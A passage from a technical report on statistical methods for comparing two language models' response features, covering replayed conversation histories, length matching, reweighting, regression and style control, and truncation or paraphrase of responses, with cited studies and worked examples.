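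Even when the user's turns are scripted, the models see different text because each model's earlier replies remain in its context. *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs* (2025) acknowledges this in its protocol, which standardises the opening prompt and the user's feedback. Earlier replies can affect later ones, so a model that began with a long, formatted answer may continue in that style. To isolate this influence, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replays finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged and intervenes on the assistant's earlier turns. It includes a length-matched control, which is sensible because the intervention could also change how much text the model sees.

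Replaying the same complete history to both models also removes this difference. Williams and colleagues cut a logged conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write only the next response. The two models' responses then form an ordinary within-prompt pair, with the history as a long prompt. The method can't show how users would have adapted to the new model, although simulating further turns didn't meaningfully improve the predictions in preliminary experiments.

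A conversation history contains replies written by some model, and those replies influence whichever model continues it. Chen, Li and colleagues tested this on scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed in their own conversations. When the failing model received the passing model's full history and wrote only the final response, it passed 62.5% of the time. When the passing model received the failing model's history, it failed 60.4% of the time. When models continued their own earlier histories, none of the verdicts changed. The test used only scenarios on which the models disagreed, so a borrowed history probably has a smaller effect on an average conversation.

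The style of earlier replies in a shared prompt can change which model looks better. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), a study of role-playing, kept the user's turns and the events of the story fixed and rewrote the character's earlier replies in two versions, one in a better style and one in a worse style. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro after the well-written history and below it after the poorly written one.

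A researcher who replays conversation histories should therefore use equal numbers from each model and report results for the two halves separately. If Model A asks more clarifying questions whichever model wrote the earlier replies, the history probably doesn't explain the difference. If Model A asks more only after its own replies, the difference may come from a style already present in the conversation. The researcher should also resample turns from the same conversation together, as with repeated responses to one prompt.

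Freely developing conversations are still the most realistic choice for studying what users of a product experience. Topic drift is then part of the models' effect, and a researcher can report it as such without treating every resulting feature of the text as a separate disposition.

### Showing the reader model the prompt

Even when responses are paired, the reader model needs to receive the prompt with each one. If it receives only the reply, its activations are the same whatever the user asked, which is why Kempf and colleagues include the prompt. A language model processes each token using the text before it, so when the prompt is included, the activations on a reply such as "Yes" can carry information about what the user asked.

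The choice to pool over only the response tokens matters because both members of a pair contain the same prompt. If prompt tokens counted, a feature active anywhere in the prompt would be marked present for both models, whatever they wrote. In the earlier example, suppose the prompt activates the feature in 90 of the 120 pairs where only Model A's response shows it and in 60 of the 80 where only Model B's does. Counting prompt tokens would move these 150 pairs into the cell for both models. That would leave 30 pairs for Model A only and 20 for Model B only, a difference of 1 point, and the feature would drop off the list. If the two models' prompts came from different logs, counting prompt tokens would instead add the difference in topic directly to the feature frequencies.

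When the reader model is given the prompt along with the response, the prompt's topic can carry over into the response's features. For example, a bare refusal to answer a question about explosives might activate a feature for weapons even though the refusal doesn't mention any. Both of the compared models receive the same prompt, but a longer response has more tokens on which this could happen. Running the reader model with and without the prompt shows which differences depend on it, and reading a few responses shows whether the prompt clarified their meaning or only added its topic.

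In a replayed conversation, the reader model should be given the whole shared history, but the count should cover only the new response. Long histories may not fit. The SAE interface has a limit of 2,048 tokens, so a history of 1,500 tokens leaves only 548 for the response. If the history is shortened, it should be shortened in the same way for both models. If either response in a pair still doesn't fit, both should be left out, so that the limit doesn't remove only the longer answers.

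## Selecting, reweighting and adjusting responses statistically

A researcher can remove differences in length and layout from a within-prompt comparison without cutting or rewriting the responses. They can keep only responses that resemble each other on the surface, give some responses more weight than others, or include the surface property in a regression. Each method gives an adjusted difference, which has a different meaning from the raw difference.

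### What an adjusted difference estimates

Unlike the prompt, which the researcher chooses before either model responds, response length depends on the model. It is a mediator, meaning a variable that the model affects and that in turn affects the measured feature. The raw difference in frequency includes the model's effect through length, and estimates how much more often Model A's users would encounter the feature than Model B's users. Adjusting for length instead estimates how the models would differ if their responses were equally long.

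Adjusting for length can remove the difference that the researcher wants to find, a problem statisticians call over-adjustment. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions about medicines, and every answer is 200 tokens long without a warning. Model A adds a 100-token warning to 400 of its answers, and Model B does so for 100 of its answers. A feature for warnings is active in 40% of Model A's responses and 10% of Model B's, a difference of 30 percentage points. But every 300-token response contains a warning and no 200-token response does, so the difference is zero when responses of equal length are compared. The adjustment has removed Model A's greater caution because that caution made its answers longer.

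The same numbers could come from a real surface confound. Perhaps Model A writes longer answers for some unrelated reason, and both models end every long answer with a stock line about consulting a doctor. An adjusted difference of zero would then describe the two models well. A table of lengths and feature activations would be the same in both cases, so no statistical method can distinguish them from the table alone. The researcher has to read the responses or run an experiment that changes length directly.

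People who compare models disagree about whether to adjust for style at all. Some consider style part of the behaviour, because users receive the whole response and a model that usually explains more is more explanatory. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, note that choosing the right length is implicitly part of summarizing, since a shorter or longer summary may be better depending on what the reader needs. Others consider style a nuisance, because a developer can change a model's typical length with one line in a system prompt. They argue that a trait hardly counts as a value if it disappears when the model writes more briefly.

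The raw difference suits a claim about what users will encounter. For a claim about a disposition, the raw difference is often too large, and the adjusted one can be too small, as with the warnings. It makes sense to report both and to name every property in the adjustment. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) likewise recommend that chatbot leaderboards show raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

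### How adjustment can create a difference

Adjusting for a mediator can produce a false difference as well as hide a real one. Researchers who run experiments on people call this post-treatment bias. The treatment is whatever the experimenter varies, which in a model comparison is the choice of model. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, list three common ways to cause it: controlling for a variable the treatment may have affected, dropping observations because of such a variable, and analysing only a subset defined by one. Regression on length does the first, and length matching does the second. Montgomery and colleagues consider avoiding these practices one of the most important improvements experimenters in political science could make.

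Coppock (2019) gives an example from an audit experiment in which researchers emailed election officials the same question about voting, but varied the sender's name. Officials replied to 70.5% of the emails with non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those with Latino names. The researchers also compared how friendly the replies were. But the name affected who replied, so the two sets of replies came from different mixes of officials. If some unfriendly officials answered curtly when the name was white and ignored the email when it was Latino, the replies to Latino names could look friendlier even though these senders were treated worse.

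Comparing only the answers that two models give, after leaving out their refusals, raises the same problem. Each official received only one email, so nobody knows whether an official who replied to one name would have replied to the other. Two models, however, can both receive every prompt, so the researcher can compare their answers to the prompts that both answered. The result is valid only for those prompts, and it is somewhat noisy because a model may answer a prompt once and refuse it the next time.

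The advantage disappears if the researcher adjusts for length and ignores which prompt each response answers. In an invented example, half of 1,000 prompts are simple and half are complex. A feature for technical terms is active in 50% of the responses to complex prompts and 10% of the responses to simple ones, regardless of which model wrote them or how long they are.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
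| Long responses to complex prompts | 500 | 200 |
| Long responses to simple prompts | 300 | 0 |
| Short responses to complex prompts | 0 | 300 |
| Short responses to simple prompts | 200 | 500 |
| Feature frequency in all responses | 30% | 30% |
| Feature frequency in long responses | 35% | 50% |
| Feature frequency in short responses | 10% | 25% |

The raw comparison correctly shows no difference, but within the long responses or the short ones, Model B appears 15 points more technical. Model B writes long responses only to complex prompts, while Model A also writes them for many simple ones, so their long responses come from different mixes of prompts. Comparing responses of the same length to the same kind of prompt brings the difference back to zero.

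Properties of the prompt, such as its topic, language or difficulty, are safer to adjust for because neither model can affect them. In experiments on people, measuring participants' characteristics beforehand can prime them to respond differently, as Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. Language models never see the labels that a researcher gives to the prompts, so labelling cannot prime them, and the researcher can sort prompts in as much detail as the sample allows.

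### Matching responses by length

The simplest adjustment is to keep a within-prompt pair only if its two responses are about equally long. A ratio is a better criterion than a fixed number of tokens, since 20 extra tokens matter far more in a 40-token response than in a 500-token one. A 20% tolerance keeps pairs in which the longer response has at most 1.2 times as many tokens as the shorter one, counted with the reader model's tokenizer.

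Matching can be very wasteful. The table below assumes that the ratio of Model A's length to Model B's varies between prompts, with about two-thirds of the ratios within a factor of 1.65 of the typical one. (The logarithm of the ratio has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5.)

| Typical length ratio | Pairs left out of 1,000 at 20% tolerance | At 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 280 | 150 |
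| 1.5 | 210 | 110 |
| 2 | 110 | 60 |
| 7.3 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

The last row has the length ratio of the two Qwen models. Real lengths might vary more than the table assumes, which would leave a few pairs, but those pairs would not support conclusions about either model.

A looser tolerance keeps more pairs but also more of the length effect. If Model A's response were always 20% longer, the difference in length alone could still produce a gap of up to 6.7 points, depending on how common the feature is, compared with up to 3.5 points at 10%. After matching, the researcher should check whether one model still tends to write the longer response.

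The matched pairs may also be unrepresentative of the original ones. Bare refusals are all short, so two of them match easily. Suppose both models refuse the same 100 of 1,000 prompts in sentences of similar length, so that all 100 pairs match, along with 20% of the other 900. Refusals then make up 36% of the 280 matched pairs, compared with 10% of the original pairs. Features for apologies have much more influence on the list as a result, although the researcher only meant to control for length. A table of topics, languages, refusals and formatting before and after matching would reveal this, and matching separately within answers and within refusals would prevent it.

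Matching by length can also select responses that are, by chance, unusual for their model. Suppose Model A usually answers a prompt in about 600 tokens and Model B in about 400. A pair matched at 490 tokens combines an unusually short response from Model A with an unusually long one from Model B. If Model A left out its usual example and Model B added one, the pair misrepresents both models. Sampling several responses from each model and choosing the pair closest in length would keep more prompts in the comparison, but it would select even more strongly for unusual responses.

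A safer procedure uses two rounds of sampling. The researcher first finds prompts on which the models write responses of similar length, preferably on average over several samples. The researcher then discards the first responses, collects new responses to the same prompts and compares all of those. The selection causes no post-treatment bias because it doesn't depend on the new responses. Their lengths will differ somewhat more than in the first round, because some of the first matches were due to chance. The result applies only to prompts that lead both models to write at similar lengths, such as requests for a 200-word biography.

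### Reweighting responses

Reweighting keeps all the responses but changes how much each one counts. Suppose that 80% of Model A's responses are long and 20% are short, while Model B has the opposite mix. A feature is active in 50% of long responses and 10% of short ones, whichever model wrote them. Its raw frequencies are

$$F_A = 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.42 \qquad F_B = 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.18$$

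The researcher can compare the models at the same mix by weighting each model's responses to be half long and half short. Each of Model A's long responses gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each short one gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. For Model B, long responses get 2.5 and short ones get 0.625. Both frequencies become 30%, and the 24-point difference disappears.

The price is precision, because Model A's few short responses now supply half of its estimate. The effective sample size gives a rough measure of the loss. It is the number of equally weighted responses that would give about the same precision:

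$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{800 \times 0.625^2 + 200 \times 2.5^2} = 640$$

So the 1,000 responses from Model A have an effective sample size of 640. When responses are weighted to an equal mix of long and short, the effective sample size is the actual number of responses multiplied by $4s(1-s)$, where *s* is the share of long responses before weighting. This factor falls quickly once either kind of response becomes rare.

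| Long responses from Model A | Weight of each short response | What 1,000 responses count as |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.25 | 960 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 640 |
| 90% | 5 | 360 |
| 95% | 10 | 190 |
| 99% | 50 | 40 |

The last row shows poor overlap. Model A has only ten short responses, and together they carry as much weight as the other 990. If seven of the ten happen to be greetings, greetings make up more than a third of Model A's weighted text. If all of Model A's responses were long, there would be no short responses to reweight, and the data would contain no information about how Model A writes short ones.

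Dividing responses into cells by hand becomes impractical when they differ in length, headings, bullets, tables and bold type all at once. The usual solution is to train a model, often a logistic regression, to predict which system wrote a response from its surface properties *x*. If $e(x)$ is the predicted probability that Model A wrote it, and the comparison has equally many responses from each model, the weights are

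$$w_A = \frac{1}{e(x)} \qquad\qquad w_B = \frac{1}{1-e(x)}$$

These weights give each set of responses the surface properties of the two sets combined. In the example, a long response comes from Model A with probability 0.8, so Model A's long responses get a weight of 1.25 and its short ones get 5. These are twice the earlier weights, which doesn't change the result.

The predictor should receive only surface properties. A classifier that reads whole responses, like one of those that Sun and colleagues trained, would be useless here because it could identify Model A by its cautious advice, and the weights would then remove the difference in caution along with the difference in bullets. The surface properties also need to be chosen carefully. Length and heading counts clearly measure form, but a count of phrases such as "consult a doctor" measures what the model tells people to do.

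High classifier accuracy is a warning here, because it means that hardly any of Model A's responses have surface properties like those of Model B's, and the weights become extreme. Since markdown alone often identifies a chat model, poor overlap may be common among chatbots. Weighting succeeds if it makes the two sets alike. Afterward, the average length and the rates of tables, headings and bold type should be nearly equal, and so should the averages of their combinations, such as long responses with tables.

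Extreme weights have two common remedies. One is to drop responses whose predicted probability $e(x)$ is, for example, above 0.9 or below 0.1, then fit the predictor again. The other is to give Model A's responses a weight of $1-e(x)$ and Model B's a weight of $e(x)$. These weights never exceed 1, and they favour kinds of response that both models write often. Both remedies make the estimate more stable by changing which responses it describes. The result may apply only to medium-length answers with a few bullets, even if each model usually writes something else.

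Reweighting for length alone can also change the mix of prompts, as it did in the example with simple and complex questions. Adding prompt type to the predictor helps, and a table of topics after weighting shows whether it helped enough. To estimate uncertainty, the researcher can resample whole prompts and refit the predictor each time, so that the confidence interval also reflects errors in the weights.

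### Adjusting with a regression

A regression can estimate how strongly length relates to the outcome and predict the outcome at equal length. Stiennon and colleagues used an early form of this for summaries of Reddit posts, fitting a logistic regression to people's choices between pairs of summaries. The inputs were the systems that wrote the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting this logarithm to zero gives the predicted preference at equal length. The adjustment lowered people's preference for summaries by models trained on human feedback over human-written ones by about 5%, but people still preferred the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time.

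Chatbot Arena uses a similar method, known as style control, to adjust its rankings. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, describe the method and apply it to a benchmark with a language model as the judge. For length, the regression uses a standardised version of

$$\frac{L_A-L_B}{L_A+L_B}$$

where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths in tokens. For responses of 500 and 520 tokens, the size of this quantity is 0.02. For 20 and 40 tokens, it is 0.33, although the absolute difference is also 20. The regression includes the same ratio for the density of headings, bold type and lists. The ratio suits length better than it suits these elements. If only one response has any headings, the ratio is at its maximum whether there is one heading or thirty, and if neither has any, it is undefined and the researcher has to set it to zero.

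Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, combine a length adjustment with an SAE. They wanted to know which properties make a language model prefer one response to another. Their SAE reads the difference between numerical representations of the two responses, so a feature can be positive or negative depending on which response shows the property more. For each feature, they take the pairs in which it is active and fit

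$$\Pr(y_i=1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta D_i + \gamma x_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the judge prefers the second response, $D_i$ is 1 if the feature is positive and 0 if it is negative, and $x_i$ is the standardised difference in word count. The function σ converts any number into a probability. The length-controlled effect is the average change in the predicted probability when the feature switches from negative to positive while the length difference stays as it is:

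$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left[\sigma(\alpha+\beta+\gamma x_i)-\sigma(\alpha+\gamma x_i)\right]$$

Wedgwood and colleagues introduced the length term because feature activations often correlate with superficial properties, especially length. But a feature's effect at a fixed length is hard to interpret when the feature itself reflects length. In their data from a forum for academics, many features represented how wordy or formal a response was, and the effect of wordiness at a fixed word count doesn't mean much.

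In a comparison of two models, the outcome is whether the feature is active, so the regression needs a different form. One option is to take the pairs that McNemar's test uses, where only one response has the feature, and add length:

$$\Pr(\text{the feature is active in A's response}) = \sigma\!\left(\beta + \gamma \ln\frac{T_A}{T_B}\right)$$

If the two responses are equally long, the logarithm is zero and $\sigma(\beta)$ is the share of these pairs in which Model A shows the feature. A share of one half means no difference between the models. In the earlier invented example, the responses differed on the feature in 200 pairs, and Model A had it in 120 of them. Suppose the 200 pairs divide by length as follows.

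| | Feature only in A's response | Feature only in B's response |
|---|---|---|
| A's response is twice as long | 70 | 30 |
| The responses are equally long | 50 | 50 |

The regression gives β = 0 and γ = 1.2, so the raw 4-point difference comes entirely from the pairs in which Model A wrote more. If the split had been 60 to 40 in both rows, γ would be zero and Model A's lead would remain. The method keeps each response with its prompt, which avoids the problem in the example with simple and complex questions. It can still over-adjust. For example, a model that writes long answers because it adds warnings would lose credit for the warnings.

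Regressions also depend on the assumed relationship between length and the feature. The counting formula from earlier in the report suggests a useful one for single responses. If a feature is active on each token with probability *p*, its frequency *F* in responses of *T* tokens satisfies

$$\ln\bigl(-\ln(1-F)\bigr) = \ln T + \ln\bigl(-\ln(1-p)\bigr)$$

The expression on the left is known in statistical software as a complementary log-log link. In a regression with this link, the coefficient on ln *T* is 1 if longer responses simply have more chances to activate the feature. The coefficient should be near 0 for a greeting, which occurs once regardless of the response's length. A value well above 1 suggests that long responses contain a kind of passage that short ones lack. The coefficient therefore helps to identify how length affects a feature as well as correct for that effect.

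The relationship between length and preference often varies with the length of the answer and with who wrote it. In the votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed, an increase of one standard deviation in the length difference went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among answers below the median length, but only 6.3% among longer ones. In Stiennon and colleagues' data on summaries of news articles, 100 extra characters went with a gain of 0.14 points on a seven-point scale for the reference summaries and 1.28 points for one of their models. A regression can allow for both kinds of variation by fitting a separate curve for each model instead of one straight line. The difference between models at equal length then depends on which length the researcher chooses, so a single adjusted number is no longer enough.

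Li, Chiang and colleagues tested style control by giving the same model different instructions about style and measuring its score against a fixed opponent, before and after adjusting for style. If the instructions changed only the style and the adjustment worked perfectly, all of a model's adjusted scores would be equal.

| Instruction | Llama 3.1 70B, raw | Llama 3.1 70B, adjusted | Gemini 1.5 Flash, raw | Gemini 1.5 Flash, adjusted |
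|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 44.5 | 41.7 | 78.6 | 75.5 |
| As much detail as possible | 53.5 | 39.8 | 80.0 | 71.2 |
| Chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 | 68.2 | 61.5 |
| As much markdown as possible | 44.9 | 34.9 | 74.5 | 69.3 |
| No markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| Highest minus lowest | 16.0 | 6.8 | 18.3 | 14.0 |

Li, Chiang and colleagues emphasise that the adjustment removed the advantage of asking for more detail. It also removed more than half of the overall spread for Llama, but less than a quarter for Gemini. When Llama was told to use more markdown, its raw score was almost the same as without an instruction, but its adjusted score was 6.8 points lower. Either the adjustment penalised the markdown too heavily, or the instruction made the answers worse and the judge's bias towards markdown had hidden it. Telling a model to change its style can also change its content,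 so the test does not show which explanation is right.

Researchers could apply the same test to features by comparing one model's responses with and without an instruction to be brief. If a feature still differs after the length adjustment, they should be more careful about that feature when comparing two different models.

Regression keeps every pair, which can conceal poor overlap. In the Qwen comparison, a regression would produce an adjusted difference and a confidence interval even if the two models never wrote equally long responses to the same prompt. The estimate would then depend almost entirely on extrapolation. Length matching would leave no pairs, making the lack of overlap obvious. Counting the matched pairs first is a quick way to check whether the data can support a regression.

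### What style adjustment does to votes

The best large-scale evidence on style adjustment comes from people's preferences between chatbots. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site where users see responses from two anonymous models and choose the better one. Their regression estimates a rating for each model while controlling for differences in style between the two responses.

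When the regression adjusted only for formatting, one standard deviation more bold type went with 20.4% higher odds of winning. Adding length and properties of the language, such as variety of vocabulary, lowered the figure on the same votes to 11.0%. Nearly half of the association with bold type therefore overlapped with other properties, mostly because longer answers also tend to contain more bold type. For lists, the association in the full regression was only 1.7% and no longer statistically significant. None of these figures measures the effect of adding bold type or a list to an otherwise identical answer.

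The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. GPT-OSS-120B, which Jiang and colleagues had found to use tables often, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. The study gives little support for treating the adjusted ranking as the true one. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven capability benchmarks, and adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven, though each change was small enough to be due to chance. Good models may structure their answers well because they understand the question, in which case the adjustment removes some of the credit for their ability along with the effect of formatting.

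Style adjustment also changes the assessment of SimPO, a method for fine-tuning a model on preferences. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) compared the LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) scores of gemma-2-9b-it and a version fine-tuned with SimPO.

| Category | Gain from SimPO, raw | Gain with style control |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 20 | 15 |
| Chinese | 40 | 27 |
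| Coding | 19 | 6 |
| Mathematics | 10 | −12 |

The scores use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of direct comparisons. Most of the overall gain remains after the adjustment, so style doesn't explain all of it. In mathematics, the gain becomes a loss. If the adjustment is about right, voters liked the fine-tuned model's mathematics answers for their presentation rather than their content.

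Boughorbel and colleagues then looked for an explanation in the models' internal features using a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that learns one set of features for two models. They report that features for safety and content moderation became 32.8% more prominent after SimPO. That figure is the relative increase in these features' share of each model's distinctive features, which rose from 16.07% to 21.35%. These percentages match 18 features out of 112 and 19 out of 89. The number of safety features apparently rose by only one, and their share grew mainly because the total was smaller, so the increase doesn't by itself show a change in disposition. Style control doesn't help with this claim because it adjusts the votes, not the features.

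All these results, including those of Wedgwood and colleagues, concern preferences, so the effect sizes don't carry over to feature frequencies. An extra table may barely affect a vote, but it will activate a feature for tables. The correlations between surface properties do carry over, because they are in the responses themselves. If long answers also have more bold type, a researcher who adjusts feature differences for length alone will also remove part of the effect of bold type. The separate coefficients will change whenever the researcher adds another property to the regression.

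Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tested models that predict preferences and applied style control to three sets of labels. Style control made little difference to the results for labels from trained experts, but changed them considerably for labels from Chatbot Arena users and from GPT-4. A language model that checks hypotheses by judging which response is "more careful" may be similarly influenced by length and headings, even after the researcher has adjusted the feature frequencies.

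Many choices of tolerance, weights and regression terms are defensible, so a researcher could try several and keep the one that preserves an attractive result. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore suggest specifying the adjusted rankings in advance and publishing them beside the raw one. In a feature comparison, the researcher would choose the surface properties and the method before looking at the ranked list, then report the raw difference, the adjusted difference and the effective sample size for every feature that supports a hypothesis.

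## Changing the responses before comparing them

A researcher can make two models' responses look more alike before the reader model sees them by cutting long responses, asking both models for a particular length or layout, removing markdown, or having a third model rewrite everything. Unlike a statistical adjustment, these methods change the text itself. Each also changes other properties of the text, and sometimes removes the behaviour that the researcher wanted to compare.

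### Cutting responses to the same length

Truncation keeps the first *k* tokens of each response and discards the rest. Among responses with at least *k* tokens, it removes the counting effect. It also takes almost no extra compute when the comparison uses activations, because the activations on the first *k* tokens don't depend on what follows. The researcher can reuse them and pool over only those tokens. A judge, however, has to read the shortened responses again.

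Cutting responses to their first *k* tokens still leaves differences in length when some responses have fewer than *k* tokens. Cutting the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one removes these differences, but it compares a complete answer with the beginning of another. For the two Qwen models, a typical pair would contain the fine-tuned model's whole answer and about the first seventh of the original model's.

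Cutting responses to the same length can create a difference where none existed. Suppose both models end 40% of their medical answers with advice to see a doctor, but Model A's answers have 400 tokens and Model B's have 100. Cutting every answer to 100 tokens removes all of Model A's closing advice and none of Model B's, so Model B appears more cautious by 40 percentage points.

Truncation also gives openings more influence, and openings are unusually distinctive. Sun and colleagues found that a classifier correctly identified which model wrote a response about half the time from the first token alone, compared with 20% or 25% for random guessing. With a small *k*, features for phrases like "Certainly!" make up more of the list.

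As part of a fine-tuning experiment, Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, counted what truncation removes from a set of chatbot responses. Han trained Qwen3.8-27B to write shorter, plainer Korean. Afterward, the model answered slightly more of the questions in KoBBQ, a benchmark of social bias, that don't provide enough information for an answer. The correct choice for these questions is "unknown". To test whether the shortness of the training texts caused the change, Han trained the model on three versions of the same 519 responses, with three runs per version. Han then measured the share of 8,139 such questions that the model answered instead of choosing "unknown". Before training, that share was 18.59%.

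| Training texts | Change in answer rate in each run (points) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Full responses (median 1,076 characters) | −1.388, −1.597, −1.597 | −1.528 |
| Full responses, truncated | −0.577, −0.012, −0.872 | −0.487 |
| Responses rewritten in the short style (median 143 characters) | +1.339, +0.455, +0.651 | +0.815 |

The truncated texts closely matched the rewritten ones in length (r = 0.9964). Han had decided in advance to attribute the effect to length if the result fell in the range of the rewritten texts, and to the rewriting if it fell in the range of the full responses. It fell between the two. Truncation had changed more than length. The share of texts with a clarifying question fell from 33.7% to 8.7%, the share with hedges from 51.5% to 23.5%, and the share with lists from 58.0% to 15.2%. Han explains that the opening of a response commits to an answer, while questions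 and qualifications tend to come later.

Han then built short training texts that kept the hedges and questions, but the results were inconclusive, ranging from −2.519 to +1.708 points across three runs.

Han truncated the model's training texts but not the responses it wrote afterwards, which stayed at about 1,300 characters. The answer rates therefore don't show what happens when a researcher truncates responses. The counts of questions and hedges are more useful here because they show what truncation removes from ordinary chatbot responses.

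Comparing the last *k* tokens as well as the first recovers closing advice, offers and caveats. If Model A shows a feature more often than the other model in both windows, the difference probably doesn't depend on where the responses are cut.

### Asking for the same length or layout

Adding an instruction to every prompt can make responses more alike without cutting them. Sun and colleagues asked four open-weight models for one paragraph of at most 100 words. Their classifier still identified the right model 93.0% of the time, compared with 96.3% without the instruction, so the shorter responses kept most of the signs that distinguish the models. Asking for plain text had a similarly small effect.

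When models are instructed to be brief, each model determines what its response leaves out. One might keep a safety warning and drop an example, while another does the opposite. This helps show what the models prioritise when space is short, but people who never ask for brevity may get something different. A claim about ordinary use still needs responses generated without the instruction.

Han used length instructions to study another side effect of the fine-tuning. Korean rules for selling investments require certain warnings, such as that investors may lose their principal. The model trained on the short style gave the required warnings about 22 percentage points less often than the original model. Han then asked both models for responses of 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters. The gap shrank to between 3 and 5 points at the two longer settings and was indistinguishable from zero at the two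 shorter ones. An earlier regression on length had reversed the sign of the gap, which Han attributes to over-adjustment.

Length therefore seems sufficient to produce most of the gap. But the fine-tuned model still didn't give warnings reliably when the lengths were equal. According to Han, the original model also lost most of its warnings when its responses had to be short. A third model, which Han had trained specifically to give the warnings, gave them about 60 to 82 points more often than the original at every requested length, so even a 100-character response evidently has room for one.

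These figures have some limitations. The 22-point gap comes from 48 prompts, and the later gaps come from an expanded set of 192. Han's two automatic detectors agree much less often on some models' responses than on others'. Han also acknowledges that the stored records can't confirm which model produced the responses about investments.

Instructing models to respond in the same form also doesn't guarantee that they will. When Han asked for 800 characters, the original model's median response had 1,062 characters, while that of the model trained to give warnings had 620. Han kept all the responses and grouped them by the length requested, which avoids post-treatment bias. Researchers should still report the actual lengths, because an instruction that one model follows and the other ignores can widen the difference it was meant to remove.

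### Removing the formatting

The simplest way to remove markdown is to delete the hashes, asterisks and pipes with search patterns, leaving code blocks alone. This keeps all the words, and features for the symbols themselves no longer activate. But the text keeps its structure, with tables left as series of short noun phrases and lists as series of fragments, so some formatting features will still differ.

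A language model can turn the fragments into sentences, but it may change the content as it does so. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses an early design of this kind. It is a benchmark for reward models, which score responses during chatbot training, and it contains each answer in three styles. The first is GPT-4o's usual detailed answer with markdown. Liu and colleagues then told GPT-4o to remove the markdown without altering the content, which produced the second style, and to summarise that plain version, which produced the third.

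The second step seems to have removed more than markdown. Among the better answers, the average length fell only from 664 tokens to 628 for coding questions, but from 423 to 351 for chat and from 385 to 172 for safety. Markdown symbols are unlikely to make up more than half of an answer, so GPT-4o probably dropped or condensed some of the content. A comparison of the first two styles would then partly measure length and detail. Counting words before and after the edit, separately for each model, would detect this.

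The benchmark's design is also useful for testing a judge. Liu and colleagues compared every style of the correct answer with every style of the wrong one, making nine comparisons per prompt. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, one of the leading reward models of the time chose correctly only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A researcher comparing two chatbots could show the judge Model A's answer with markdown and Model B's without, then swap the formatting. If the judge rates whichever answer has markdown as "more careful", it is responding to the layout.

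### What paraphrase, translation and summary leave behind

If the suspected confound is a model's wording, another model can rewrite every response. Sun and colleagues tried this on five chat models, using GPT-4o mini as the rewriter, and trained a new classifier on each version of the text to identify which model it came from. Accuracy was 97.1% on the original responses, compared with 20% by chance, and 95.1% after they removed punctuation, markdown and extra spaces. It was 91.4% after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese, and 58.1% when each response was reduced to a one-paragraph summary.

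Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' responses differ in meaning as well as word choice. That is probably true, but a paraphrase can also preserve much of a response's form. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) test this better in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, because they combined paraphrasing with other edits and trained separate classifiers on different kinds of evidence. The classifiers had to identify which of eight models wrote a response, so chance accuracy is 12.5%.

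| Version of the responses | Accuracy with all evidence | Accuracy with length, layout, punctuation and repetition only |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Words cut from both ends | 76.1% | 48.8% |
| Formatting also removed | 71.9% | 41.9% |
| Capitals, punctuation and symbols also removed | 67.0% | 25.6% |
| Full paraphrase of the original | 71.9% | 48.1% |
| Full paraphrase, followed by all the removals above | 55.9% | 23.1% |

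Paraphrasing the whole response reduced the evidence from length and layout only slightly, from 52.4% to 48.1%. Paraphrasing alone will therefore leave most of a difference in formatting in place. Removing formatting and punctuation after the paraphrase reduced overall accuracy by another 16 points.

A classifier could still identify the source of even the most heavily edited responses more than four times as often as guessing would. The remaining differences may not be dispositions, because models can also differ in the facts and examples they choose, and none of these edits makes the responses equally long. The heaviest edits also suit a classifier better than an SAE. Text without capitals or punctuation is unlike the conversations on which Goodfire trained its SAE, so the features may activate on it unexpectedly.

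Summarizing the responses removes the most surface differences, because it makes their length and layout more similar as well as changing the words. It can also discard the one sentence that matters to the comparison. In the safety category of RM-Bench, summaries of the better answers averaged 25 tokens, which leaves little room for a caveat.

Translation is mainly useful when the two models reply in different languages, since some features activate less reliably in one language than in another. Translating only the non-English responses would give the translator's style to those responses but not to the English ones. Passing the English responses through the same translator, for instance into another language and back, treats the two sets of responses more equally.

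### The rewriter's own style

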